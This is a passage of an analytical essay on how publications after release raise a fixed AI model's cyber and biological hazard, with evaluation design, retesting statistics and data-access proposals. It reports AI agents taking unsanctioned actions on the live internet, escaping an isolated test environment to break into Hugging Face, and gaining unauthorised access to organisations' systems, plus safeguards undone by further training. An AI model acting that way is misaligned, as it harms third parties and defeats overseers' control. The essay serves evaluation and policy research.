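New biological publications can probably make a released model more dangerous too, but nobody appears to have tested the same model before and after such a publication. In the closest experiment, small models trained without a set of biology papers could answer questions about them once the relevant text was in the prompt. However, causing biological harm also takes materials and laboratory skill, so being able to answer questions is far from enough.

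### Knowledge that nobody can patch

Biological findings can't be patched the way software flaws can. A vaccine or drug can make knowledge about one disease less dangerous, but it usually takes years to develop and test, and then people have to receive it. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, developed exceptionally quickly, took most of a year. Some findings lose their value because they turn out to be wrong, but correct ones remain true, and nobody can recall every published copy.

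If we apply the earlier stock model to findings that nothing removes, the stock grows for as long as people keep publishing:

*N*(*t*) = *λut*.

Suppose ten useful items appear each year. If they are software flaws that stay open for two months on average, fewer than two are typically open at once. Biological findings that never lose their value would instead accumulate to 50 after five years, and a model released at the start could read all of them.

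But a single piece of pathogen data usually adds less to the hazard than a single software vulnerability does. An AI agent can write and test an exploit, often within minutes. In biology, someone has to obtain materials, do the work by hand, and perhaps wait days to learn that it failed. Suppose a person has the right information with probability *i*, gets the materials with probability *m*, and does the laboratory work correctly with probability *w*. If these are independent, the chance of success is *imw*. With *m* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, a publication that raises *i* from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4%. In software, where *m* and *w* are often close to 1, the same increase in *i* would raise it from about 20% to about 80%.

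For a trained biologist with a laboratory, *m* and *w* may already be high, so that person could mainly lack information. A single successful attack with a pathogen could also do far more damage than hundreds of server break-ins, so even a small rise in its probability can matter.

### What happened when models got the missing text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing dangerous subjects from the training data makes open-weight models safer. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, varying only what they filtered out. A filtered model is much like a released model when papers are published after its training cutoff, because in both cases the weights hold little of the relevant information but a user can still supply it.

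To decide what to remove, the researchers had another language model list characteristic terms from 24,453 papers on biology with possible dangerous uses. These papers are fairly harmless and stand in for hazardous material. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the first and much longer phase of training and 9.36% in the second. A weaker version used a small classifier to put harmless documents back in the second phase, so it removed only 4.96% there.

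The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about the same kind of biology. EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes open models, led the work with the UK AI Security Institute. The scores below come from EleutherAI's page describing the models, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*.

| Training data | Biology, options visible (868 questions) | Biology, each answer rated separately (1,076 questions) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
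|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter, then weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either biology test. The version with the weaker second filter therefore had a margin over guessing 50% smaller than the unfiltered model's when it could see the options, and about 84% smaller when it rated each answer separately. Its general knowledge hardly changed.

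For the most relevant test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 of the papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered them once without the abstract and once with it in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's plainer account of the work, the filtered model scores close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when both have the abstract. Since only the prompt changed, the filtered model's improvement is a large disclosure gain.

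Training the filtered models on the missing material was much harder than putting it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on 305 million tokens from papers like those that had been filtered out, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The models still scored below the unfiltered model on WMDP-Bio. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the questions differed and each abstract in the prompt contained the answer, but anyone can paste in an abstract with almost no effort.

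One safeguard, circuit breaking, did stop the models from using the abstract. It trains a model so that its internal processing of a chosen subject is scrambled. However, further training undoes it, even on ordinary Wikipedia text, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can do this training. None of the models withstood an attacker who both trained them further and supplied the abstract.

The open-book test was easy by design. Finding an answer in an abstract shows that a model can read, but not that it can plan an experiment. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can search for harmful information could read it without a model, so the model may add little. This objection is fair for single facts but weaker for tasks that take skill, since many people can read a CVE description but can't write the exploit that GPT-4 wrote from it. The evidence here doesn't show that a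 model can give the reader of a biology paper as much help.

The filtered models also differ from a real released model in lacking most of a field rather than only the newest papers. EleutherAI suggests that the filtered model fell slightly short when given the abstract because the best results combine knowledge in the weights with text in the prompt. If so, a released model that knows the older literature might make better use of a new paper than these models did. It would probably also be far more capable, because the researchers' models had at most 6.9 billion weights and were never trained to follow instructions.

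### Does web browsing raise biology scores?

A developer could test a model under conditions closer to real use by giving it the same biology tasks with web browsing on and off. The difference in performance would measure the value of everything on the web, old and new. To learn what new publications added, testers would have to repeat both tests later with the same weights.

Developers already test models that can browse. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the safety tests OpenAI ran before launching deep research, a system built to search the web, read files and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the o3 model did better with browsing than in its original system card, where it was tested without browsing. But the o3 tests measured factual accuracy, including on questions about people, so they are poor evidence of how much browsing helps with biology.

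Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find the most harm the model could do, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained it further on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing available. The resulting model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of biological risk, though it may have been marginally better than other open-weight models. These comparisons don't separate the effect of browsing, which added information, from that of the extra training, which changed the weights. The tests also used the web as it was in 2025, and anyone who downloaded gpt-oss can now connect it to a more recent version.

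### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on the laboratory barrier is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three of their five tasks formed a core sequence modelled on producing a virus in the laboratory.

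Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times.

The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to finish without the models and 40.4% to finish with them, far more than actually did. Because so few succeeded, they estimate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

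Other measures in the trial suggest some benefit. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, a larger share of the people with models reached the stage. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

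Some of the failures came from wrong information rather than poor lab technique. In one core task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. A better model or document might have prevented that. But people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be further obstacles for a real attacker.

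The trial's results apply to novices using mid-2025 models. Participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more knowledgeable model that OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests in the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks. SecureBio also found that the model gave experts meaningful help with work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, though it still needed human judgement. Hong and colleagues warn that strong test scores may overstate how much a model helps a novice in the lab, so these scores don't overturn their result. But given these scores, the trial is a poor guide to what a trained person could do with a 2026 model.

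Hong and colleagues varied access to the model and gave both groups the same internet, so they did not test the effect of newly published data. In the notation used for the PaperCut attack, they estimated *D*(*m*, *d*) − *D*(0, *d*), where *d* is everything online in the summer of 2025. To learn whether a new publication increases the model's contribution, researchers would need four groups, one for each combination of access to the model and access to the publication, and a harmless stand-in for the dangerous finding.

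Such a trial would be expensive because it would need many more participants. It would measure a difference between two differences, which has twice the variance of a single difference when the groups are the same size. To keep the same precision, each group would have to be twice as large, and there would be twice as many groups. Hong and colleagues planned for about 150 people, so detecting a difference of the size they had expected would take about 600.

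### Data that trains another model

Much new pathogen data consists of genetic sequences, protein structures and measurements, which a chatbot can't usefully read as text. Its main use in AI is to train specialised biological models, and there is some evidence that it improves them. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, review the protein model ESM3 and the genome model Evo 2, whose developers left viral data out of training. Both models did worse on tasks about viruses as a result. When some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it was not trained on.

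This further training changes Evo 2's weights, so it is not an example of a fixed model becoming more dangerous. But Wei, Siegel and Henderson point out in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that anyone can download Evo 2 and modify it. O'Brien and colleagues think a lack of good data may limit people who try to restore filtered knowledge more than a lack of computing power does. They note that the papers and questions for WMDP cost over $200,000 to assemble. If they are right about this limit, a well-organised public dataset would remove much of the difficulty.

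A fixed language model can also train a biological model itself. *ReproBAIT* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tests whether a coding agent can build and train a biological AI tool in a sandbox without internet access. When SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol the papers that describe such tools, it recovered 82% of their published performance on average. The agent's weights don't change, but its user ends up with a new model. A paper or dataset published after the agent's release could therefore add to what the agent can help someone do, even if the agent can't interpret the raw data by reading it.

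Calculating a disclosure gain from the 82% would also require the agent's results without the papers. The 82% is an average over published tools and may not hold for a tool that someone could use to cause serious harm. Predictions from such a tool would still have to work in a laboratory, where Hong's novices mostly failed.

### Should access to the most dangerous data be restricted?

Publishing pathogen data doesn't lead to any protection for the public as quick as a software patch, so the case for withholding a few kinds of data is stronger than in software. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data at a recent conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

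| Level | Data covered |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viral families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in viral families likely to infect humans |
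| BDL-4 | The same kinds of trait, where a variant exceeds known natural viruses and its family could cause a human pandemic |

Controls would become stricter at each level. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would send their code to a secure computer instead of downloading the data. The operators would check what left the computer and would not release the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. Health researchers already analyze patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, but they do not yet do large AI training runs this way.

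*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026) makes a related proposal. It recommends that governments restrict only a narrow set of pathogen data and review the restrictions regularly, while accepting that open access has served science and society well and should continue in almost every field.

Critics worry that access controls would delay the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the proposals, asks how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. This partly answers the objection, but someone would still have to recognise the outbreak and lift the restrictions quickly. Vaccine researchers may also need data on related viruses before an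 outbreak begins.

Another difficulty is that a great deal of pathogen data is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore focus on new data that isn't yet generally available. Restricting it would slow the growth of public data but wouldn't reduce what models can already use. How much this would help depends on whether models can learn things from the new data that they couldn't learn from the old. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what a virus does are especially important, but they acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, which are more widely available, the proposed levels would need revision.

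The levels may also be hard to apply. In an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the people who proposed them discuss the challenge of classifying data by the capabilities it gives a model instead of by pathogen. A list of named pathogens would be simpler to enforce, but it would miss data on an unlisted virus even if that data gave a model the same capabilities.

Governments or developers could restrict the biological tools instead. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes sorting tools by risk and checking who wants to use them. This would leave the underlying data open to researchers, but the *ReproBAIT* results suggest that if a tool's paper and training data remain public, a capable agent may be able to rebuild much of the tool for someone who failed the check. Controls on the most dangerous tools would therefore probably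 work better if they also covered their training data.

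## What does a capability evaluation done at release still tell us?

If an evaluation at release finds that a model can do something dangerous, that finding holds for as long as anyone has the weights. A finding that the model can't do it is weaker evidence, and it weakens further as people publish material that the testers couldn't have given the model. Testers can make a negative finding last longer by giving the model the kinds of material that attackers will probably have later, but they can't anticipate every kind.

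### What the result asserts

Suppose testers report that a model exploited 28 of 93 vulnerabilities, or 30%. They tested one version of the model on 10 March, in a particular agent framework, with up to 100 steps and one try per vulnerability. The model had each vulnerability's advisory but no web access. Changing any of these conditions, including the set of vulnerabilities, could change the rate.

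According to *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), a score depends on the system, the software that runs the test, the effort spent on getting good performance, the tasks sampled, and the model's earlier exposure to the answers. Only 13% of the documents in the paper's audit reported the effort spent. That figure is rough because the people who classified the documents often disagreed, but readers of most evaluations evidently can't tell how hard the testers tried.

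The 30% can also describe two different quantities. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, NIST's guidance AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar ones. For these 93 flaws, the result is 28 successes. For similar flaws in general, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 40%. This interval accounts only for chance in which flaws the testers picked.

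| Later claim | Does it follow from the result? |
|---|---|
| This version can exploit some flaws of these kinds when it has the advisory | Yes |
| It would exploit roughly 30% of similar flaws under the same conditions | Yes, within the sampling error |
| It can't exploit the other 65 flaws | No, because more tries, better tools or fuller write-ups might work |
| It will never exploit more than 40% of such flaws | No, because the interval assumes that the conditions stay the same |
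| It can help someone do only as much harm as it could in March | No, because the number of open flaws and the safeguards may have changed |

The last row reflects the difference between a model's ability and its hazard. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, also distinguishes a model's potential from actual harm.

### Why a success lasts and a failure can expire

Let *s*(*θ*, *h*, *d*) be the expected share of a fixed set of unpatched flaws that a model with weights *θ* exploits, using agent framework *h* and documents *d*. On date *t*, an attacker can choose any framework and documents that are public by then. The best rate available to the attacker is

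*s*\*(*t*) = max *s*(*θ*, *h*, *d*), over all *h* and *d* public by date *t*.

Publications accumulate, so the attacker gains options and the maximum can't fall. Some agents did worse when given a description, but an attacker can leave it out. A rate that testers achieve at release is therefore a lower bound on *s*\* at every later date, apart from sampling and scoring errors. Testers try only a few of the possible combinations, so the rate isn't an upper bound, even on release day.

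In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) also argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. They cite the CyberSecEval 2 test, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write past the end of a block of memory). When Project Naptime ran the same model in a new agent framework, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts.

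An agent can sometimes solve a task it previously failed if it is allowed more tool calls. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), researchers reran five Windows tasks that GPT-5.4 had failed, this time allowing up to 600 tool calls. The agent solved one in 317 calls and failed the other four even with all 600.

A model can also fail an evaluation because it refuses to help. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five coding agents on 13 Android apps. Claude Opus 5 refused in 42.4% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 25%, even though the researchers had the access that Anthropic gives to verified security users. The scores therefore reflect the models' willingness to help as well as their skill, and an attacker who gets around the refusals might do better.

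Outside testers often have too little time to rule out such explanations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that testers who get three weeks or less usually can't build tools for the model or repeat failed tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get only days.

Barnett and Thiergart think that testers could, in principle, rule out misuse of an existing model if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. But attackers can read everything published since the test, so a few months after release they may be better at finding those uses than the testers were.

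One solution is to give negative findings an expiry date. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of a safety claim valid for three months and for a stated model version, agent software and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the developer must repeat the evaluation. For a released model, the claim should also state the date of the information the testers supplied. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests similar "validity horizons" for models that keep learning, but negative findings about frozen models need them too.

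### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

A model can look more skilled than it is when it exploits flaws that were in its training data. One server in *MobileCybench* ran a July 2022 version of ownCloud, a file-sharing program. GPT-5.6 Sol broke in through a flaw that had been public since November 2023, more than two years before the model's training cutoff. Some successful runs against ownCloud also fetched the flaw's advisory from the web. Zhang and colleagues don't count the attack as a discovery.

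Angulo and colleagues count earlier exposure to test material as contamination only when it lets a model reach its score without using the ability the test claims to measure. Remembering old flaws inflates a model's score on a test of whether it can find unknown ones. But if the test is meant to show whether the model can help someone break into an old, unpatched server, memory is part of the hazard and testers should count it.

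It is hard to say how much memorisation inflates scores. *SEC-bench* (2025) compared 15 flaws from before each model's cutoff with 15 from after it and found no consistent advantage on the older ones. GPT-4o repaired one more of the newer flaws than of the older ones, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired one fewer, a difference of 6.7 percentage points in each case. Models also scored lower on newer flaws in *CVE-Factory*, but this isn't clear evidence of memorisation because the drop seems to come mainly from unfamiliar code. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* had only three CVEs from after the models' cutoffs, so it doesn't calculate a combined rate, which would have counted the same three flaws repeatedly.

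Testing a model without web access or advisories causes the opposite error, because it understates what the model could do once someone discloses the flaws. Suppose a test has 50 old flaws and 50 new ones, and the model gets no documents. It exploits 50% of the old flaws, partly from memory, and 20% of the new ones, for an overall score of 35%. With advisories, it would exploit 60% of the new flaws. The 35% score overstates the model's unaided skill on new flaws and understates what it could do after disclosure. Removing the old flaws from the test would correct the first error but worsen the second, because the score would fall to 20%, even further from 60%.

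### Four ways to allow for later publications

Testers have four main remedies, which measure different things.

| Remedy | What it measures | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the disclosure during the release test | Success once a flaw of this kind is public | Low, since the advisories already exist | The model may remember the flaws, and later disclosures may be of other kinds |
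| Test on flaws published after the training cutoff | Success on flaws the model can't have memorised | Waiting for enough suitable flaws | Few are available at release, and web search can reveal the answers |
| Write realistic advisories for flaws not yet public | Success just after a disclosure, without help from memory or the web | High, since testers must find, create or buy the flaws | The advisories may be clearer than real ones |
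| Re-test the same weights on each new batch of disclosures | Success with what people have actually published | Continuing, since each batch needs new tasks | Testers learn of a rise only after attackers could have used it |

Giving the model the disclosure is the easiest change to make to an existing test. BountyBench, which Stanford AI Lab describes as covering a flaw from discovery to repair, already varies how much the agent is told, from nothing about the flaw to the details of a specific one. Building the tasks used to be the slow part. Experts report spending 5 to 24 hours on each CVE, but *CVE-Factory*'s agents took 48 minutes on average.

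Testing a model on flaws published after its training cutoff protects better against memorisation, but often leaves a small sample. *PentestEval* (2025) has 208 public CVEs and 83 flaws that are undisclosed or outside the catalogue. Depending on the model, between 94 and 219 of these were undisclosed or published after its cutoff. Subtracting the 83 leaves one model with only 11 public CVEs from after its cutoff. Some developers also don't publish a cutoff, as Zhang and colleagues found with GLM-5.2.

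Recent flaws aren't a representative sample of what attackers use either. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) argues that a cutoff date excludes older techniques, which still matter because company networks often contain old software. To estimate the hazard, testers therefore need to include some old flaws and report the results separately from those for new ones.

Testers can most closely reproduce the day after a disclosure by writing advisories for unpublished flaws, but those flaws are hard to get. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a serious zero-day costs $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market. At those prices, 93 would cost $4.65 million to $9.3 million. Testers who bought them would also be paying people who sell to attackers, and would leave users exposed for as long as they kept the flaws secret.

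Testers can avoid both problems by creating flaws themselves. *ZeroDayBench*, for example, uses 22 new critical vulnerabilities in open-source programs. Testers can also look for real flaws. Zhang and colleagues found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities while building and running *MobileCybench*, and reported them to the developers. But whoever writes the advisory will know exactly how the flaw works and may explain it better than a software company would. Testers could limit this by giving a separate writer only the facts that such a company normally publishes.

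Keeping a test's answers secret is easier than keeping flaws secret, but it works only for some tests. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a known vulnerability affects a product, allows web search because its experts' verdicts aren't online. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. But when the task is to exploit a public flaw, the answer is a working exploit, and someone may already have published one. Angulo and colleagues warn more generally that a private test built from public documents the model has read doesn't help much.

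Re-testing is the only remedy that uses actual disclosures. *N-Day-Bench*, by mufeedvh, describes a test of whether models can find known vulnerabilities, with new cases from GitHub's security advisories each month. To learn about a particular released model, testers would have to keep running that version after newer ones come out. This is simple with downloaded weights, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a company can change the model it serves without changing the name.

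Most developers would probably do best to supply disclosures in the release test and re-test later. The release test gives an early warning, and the later tests show whether it was accurate. Adding a few unpublished flaws would help check how much the model's memory affected the first result.

### The cost of testing on the live web

Letting a model search the live web seems simpler, because testers don't have to choose the documents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents live web access in July 2026 so that they could find their own tools and work more like a real attacker, according to OpenAI (2026). AISI also turned off some safety filters to see what the models could do, according to its *Incident Report*.

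Across 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The agents' attempts to act against real people and organisations failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to its technical report, which Willison quotes. CyberScoop reports that AISI had intentionally allowed internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests. But nobody had told the agents what they could and couldn't do with it.

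Isolating the test isn't a complete solution. OpenAI (2026) reported that in another test that month, its models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. At the testing company Irregular, a configuration mistake connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and a model attacked a real website. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing more than 141,000 runs, Fortune (2026) reports. Many of those runs may have had no way to reach the internet, so three in 141,000 isn't the rate for live-web tests.

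Each re-test would add to the risk of unsanctioned actions. Testing a batch of 93 flaws with five tries each would take 465 attempts and, at AISI's rate, produce about 72 unsanctioned actions. A test of single flaws would probably produce fewer, because AISI's agents were attacking several connected networks, but a developer that re-tested every few months would still expose other people's systems each time.

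A safer alternative is to save a copy of the relevant advisories, patches, write-ups and tools, and let the agent search that copy on an isolated network. This is also a better experiment, because testers can run the same weights on the same flaws with the March collection and then the September collection, changing only the information. But the agent can't find a useful document that nobody thought to save.

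The isolation has to be enforced, because agents try to look things up. In *MobileCybench*, agents tried to fetch public code or version information in 15 of the 61 successful runs without source code, and the network controls blocked every attempt.

### How many vulnerabilities does a re-test need?

Suppose the model exploited 30% of the first batch at release, and testers want to know if the rate has risen to 50% on newly disclosed flaws. They choose a 5% risk of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it has. The second figure is the test's power. Comparing two separate batches of equal size requires

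*n* = [*z*₁√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

vulnerabilities in each, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. For a two-sided test with these error rates, *z*₁ = 1.96 and *z*₂ = 0.84. With *p*₁ = 0.3, *p*₂ = 0.5 and *p̄* = 0.4,

*n* = [1.96 × √0.48 + 0.84 × √0.46]² / 0.2² ≈ 93.

Smaller changes need much larger batches.

| Rise to detect | Vulnerabilities per batch |
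|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | 42 |
| 30% to 50% | 93 |
| 30% to 40% | 356 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,377 |

A developer could produce 93 tasks, but not very often. *CVE-Factory* produced 499 apparently working tasks from CVEs published between May and December 2025, and 312 of them passed a manual check. That is about 39 a month, so a batch of 93 would take more than two months. The project could have started with more CVEs, since 7,152 were published in December alone, but many of those can't be reproduced.

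Frequent re-testing also produces more false alarms. If nothing changes, 12 independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one. That chance would be somewhat lower if every batch is compared with the same release result. To keep the overall risk at 5% or less, testers could divide the 5% level for each comparison by 12, which raises the required batch size from 93 to about 164. It might be more practical to repeat the test with a second new batch before concluding that the rate has risen.

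Testing the model on each flaw more than once reduces the error due to the model's randomness. In a worked example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), ten runs per question instead of one lower the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2% to 7.5%. Extra runs may help less here, because the two batches contain different flaws. If a model always exploits some flaws and never exploits the rest, repeat runs don't reduce the error, and the testers need more flaws.

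### Is the new batch just easier?

If the weights and the agent framework haven't changed, a rise from 30% to 50% can't mean that the model has become more capable. The new advisories may be more helpful, or the new flaws may be easier to exploit. The testers may also have happened to choose an easier sample of flaws, in which case the rise isn't evidence of a greater hazard.

A change in the mix of flaws can produce the whole rise by itself. Suppose the model exploits 60% of website flaws and 10% of memory flaws in both batches. If website flaws make up 40% of the first batch and memory flaws the rest, the overall rate is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. If website flaws make up 80% of the second batch, the rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. The increase would be significant under the formula, although the model did no better on either type of flaw.

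Testers can prevent this by fixing the number of each type in advance, along with other features that affect difficulty, such as programming language and program size. They should also use the same rule for dropping flaws they can't reproduce. Even then, flaws of the same type vary, so each batch also needs a run without the advisories.

| Batch | Without advisory | With advisory | Gain (points) |
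|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| Later, if the flaws are easier | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| Later, if the advisories help more | 10% | 50% | 40 |

In both later cases, the rate with advisories is 50%. Only the unaided rate shows whether the flaws were easier to begin with. Testers have to turn off web search for the unaided runs, or the model could find the advisories. They also need more flaws to estimate a change in the gain than to estimate a change in one rate.

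Educational testing has a related method for comparing exams with different questions. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) warns that the same score on two sets of questions can represent different levels of ability, and recommends including some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both. Old flaws can serve as anchors when testing a model whose weights are fixed. If its score on them, given the same documents, changes by more than chance would explain, someone has probably altered the model or the testing software.

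Anchor flaws don't show whether the new flaws are harder. For that, testers need what *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calls common examinees, the same set of models attempting both batches. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses such a panel to place new test items on an existing scale. In the Rasch model, a simple way to construct the scale, a model of ability *a* succeeds on an item of difficulty *b* with probability

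*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

A success rate of 30% means *b* is 0.85 above *a*, and 50% means they are equal. Since *a* hasn't changed, the new batch must be 0.85 easier for this model with the advisories. Suppose a panel of other fixed models runs both batches without advisories. If its success rate rises from 20% to about 37%, which is also a change of 0.85, the flaws themselves are easier. If the panel stays at 20%, the advisories probably account for the rise.

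A panel of models should include some that succeed fairly often, because testers would learn little about difficulty from models that fail at almost everything. With enough models and flaws, testers can estimate the difficulty of each flaw using the mixed statistical models that NIST recommends, which also give sounder estimates of uncertainty.

If testers chose both batches of flaws in the same way, and those now being published really are easier to exploit, the hazard has risen even though the model is no more capable and the advisories are no more helpful.

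### Does supplying the disclosure already bound the later hazard?

Developers could argue that re-testing is unnecessary if the release test includes vulnerability disclosures. They could give the model the advisory, the patch, a technical write-up and a proof of concept for each flaw. If the model still fails, it is unlikely to succeed later with only a short advisory for a similar flaw. If it succeeds almost every time, the developers already know that it can use most future disclosures and can choose safeguards to match. A fixed model's success rate with advisories could even fall after release, as unfamiliar programs appear.

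This argument works well for ordinary software advisories, which tend to follow a pattern. Testers in March can make a reasonable guess at what a September advisory will contain. They can also give the model more detail than software companies usually publish.

The argument is weaker for other kinds of disclosure, such as a general attack method that works on many flaws or a tool that does the step at which the model fails. Project Naptime's framework was a public advance of this sort, and testers who had set a ceiling using GPT-4 Turbo's original 5% would have been badly wrong. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with only some of the skills a dangerous task requires might learn the rest from text in its prompt, and that testers can't easily predict when this would happen.

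In biology, testers can give a model published papers or harmless stand-ins, but not a finding that nobody has made yet. A new result may also be important because it differs from earlier ones.

Even a reliable ceiling on the success rate would not limit the total hazard. In the earlier formula for the stock of open flaws, *N* = *λuτ*, a release test can help estimate *u*, the share of flaws that the model can exploit. It provides no information about how many flaws people will disclose each month (*λ*) or how long systems will stay unpatched (*τ*).

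A release test that supplies the disclosures is therefore better understood as a forecast than as a bound, and re-testing can check it. If a model exploits 50% of 93 flaws at release and nothing relevant changes, its rate on a comparable later batch of 93 should fall between about 36% and 64% in 19 cases out of 20. Several results above that range, on batches of similar difficulty, would be strong evidence that people had since published a kind of help the release test left out.

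## When must a released model be assessed again, and what can then be done?

The EU's code of practice for AI developers, the California and New York laws on the most advanced models, and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI all lack an express requirement to reassess a released model when someone publishes a new vulnerability or pathogen dataset. The EU code comes closest, because its signatories must act when a model's risks change materially, and a new disclosure can change them. A developer's options after a bad reassessment result depend mostly on whether it still controls access to the model.

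### What triggers a new assessment?

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as those from biological weapons or major cyberattacks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signing the code is voluntary and gives the developers of the most advanced models one way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must fully assess these risks before releasing a model and, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, before a significant update. After release, they must monitor the model and run quicker tests at "trigger points" that they choose and justify themselves.

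The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it uses one internally that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own policy on severe risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the EU code and California's law. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds on 1 September.

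California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state.

| Text | Calendar date | Change to the model | Incident | Change in the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
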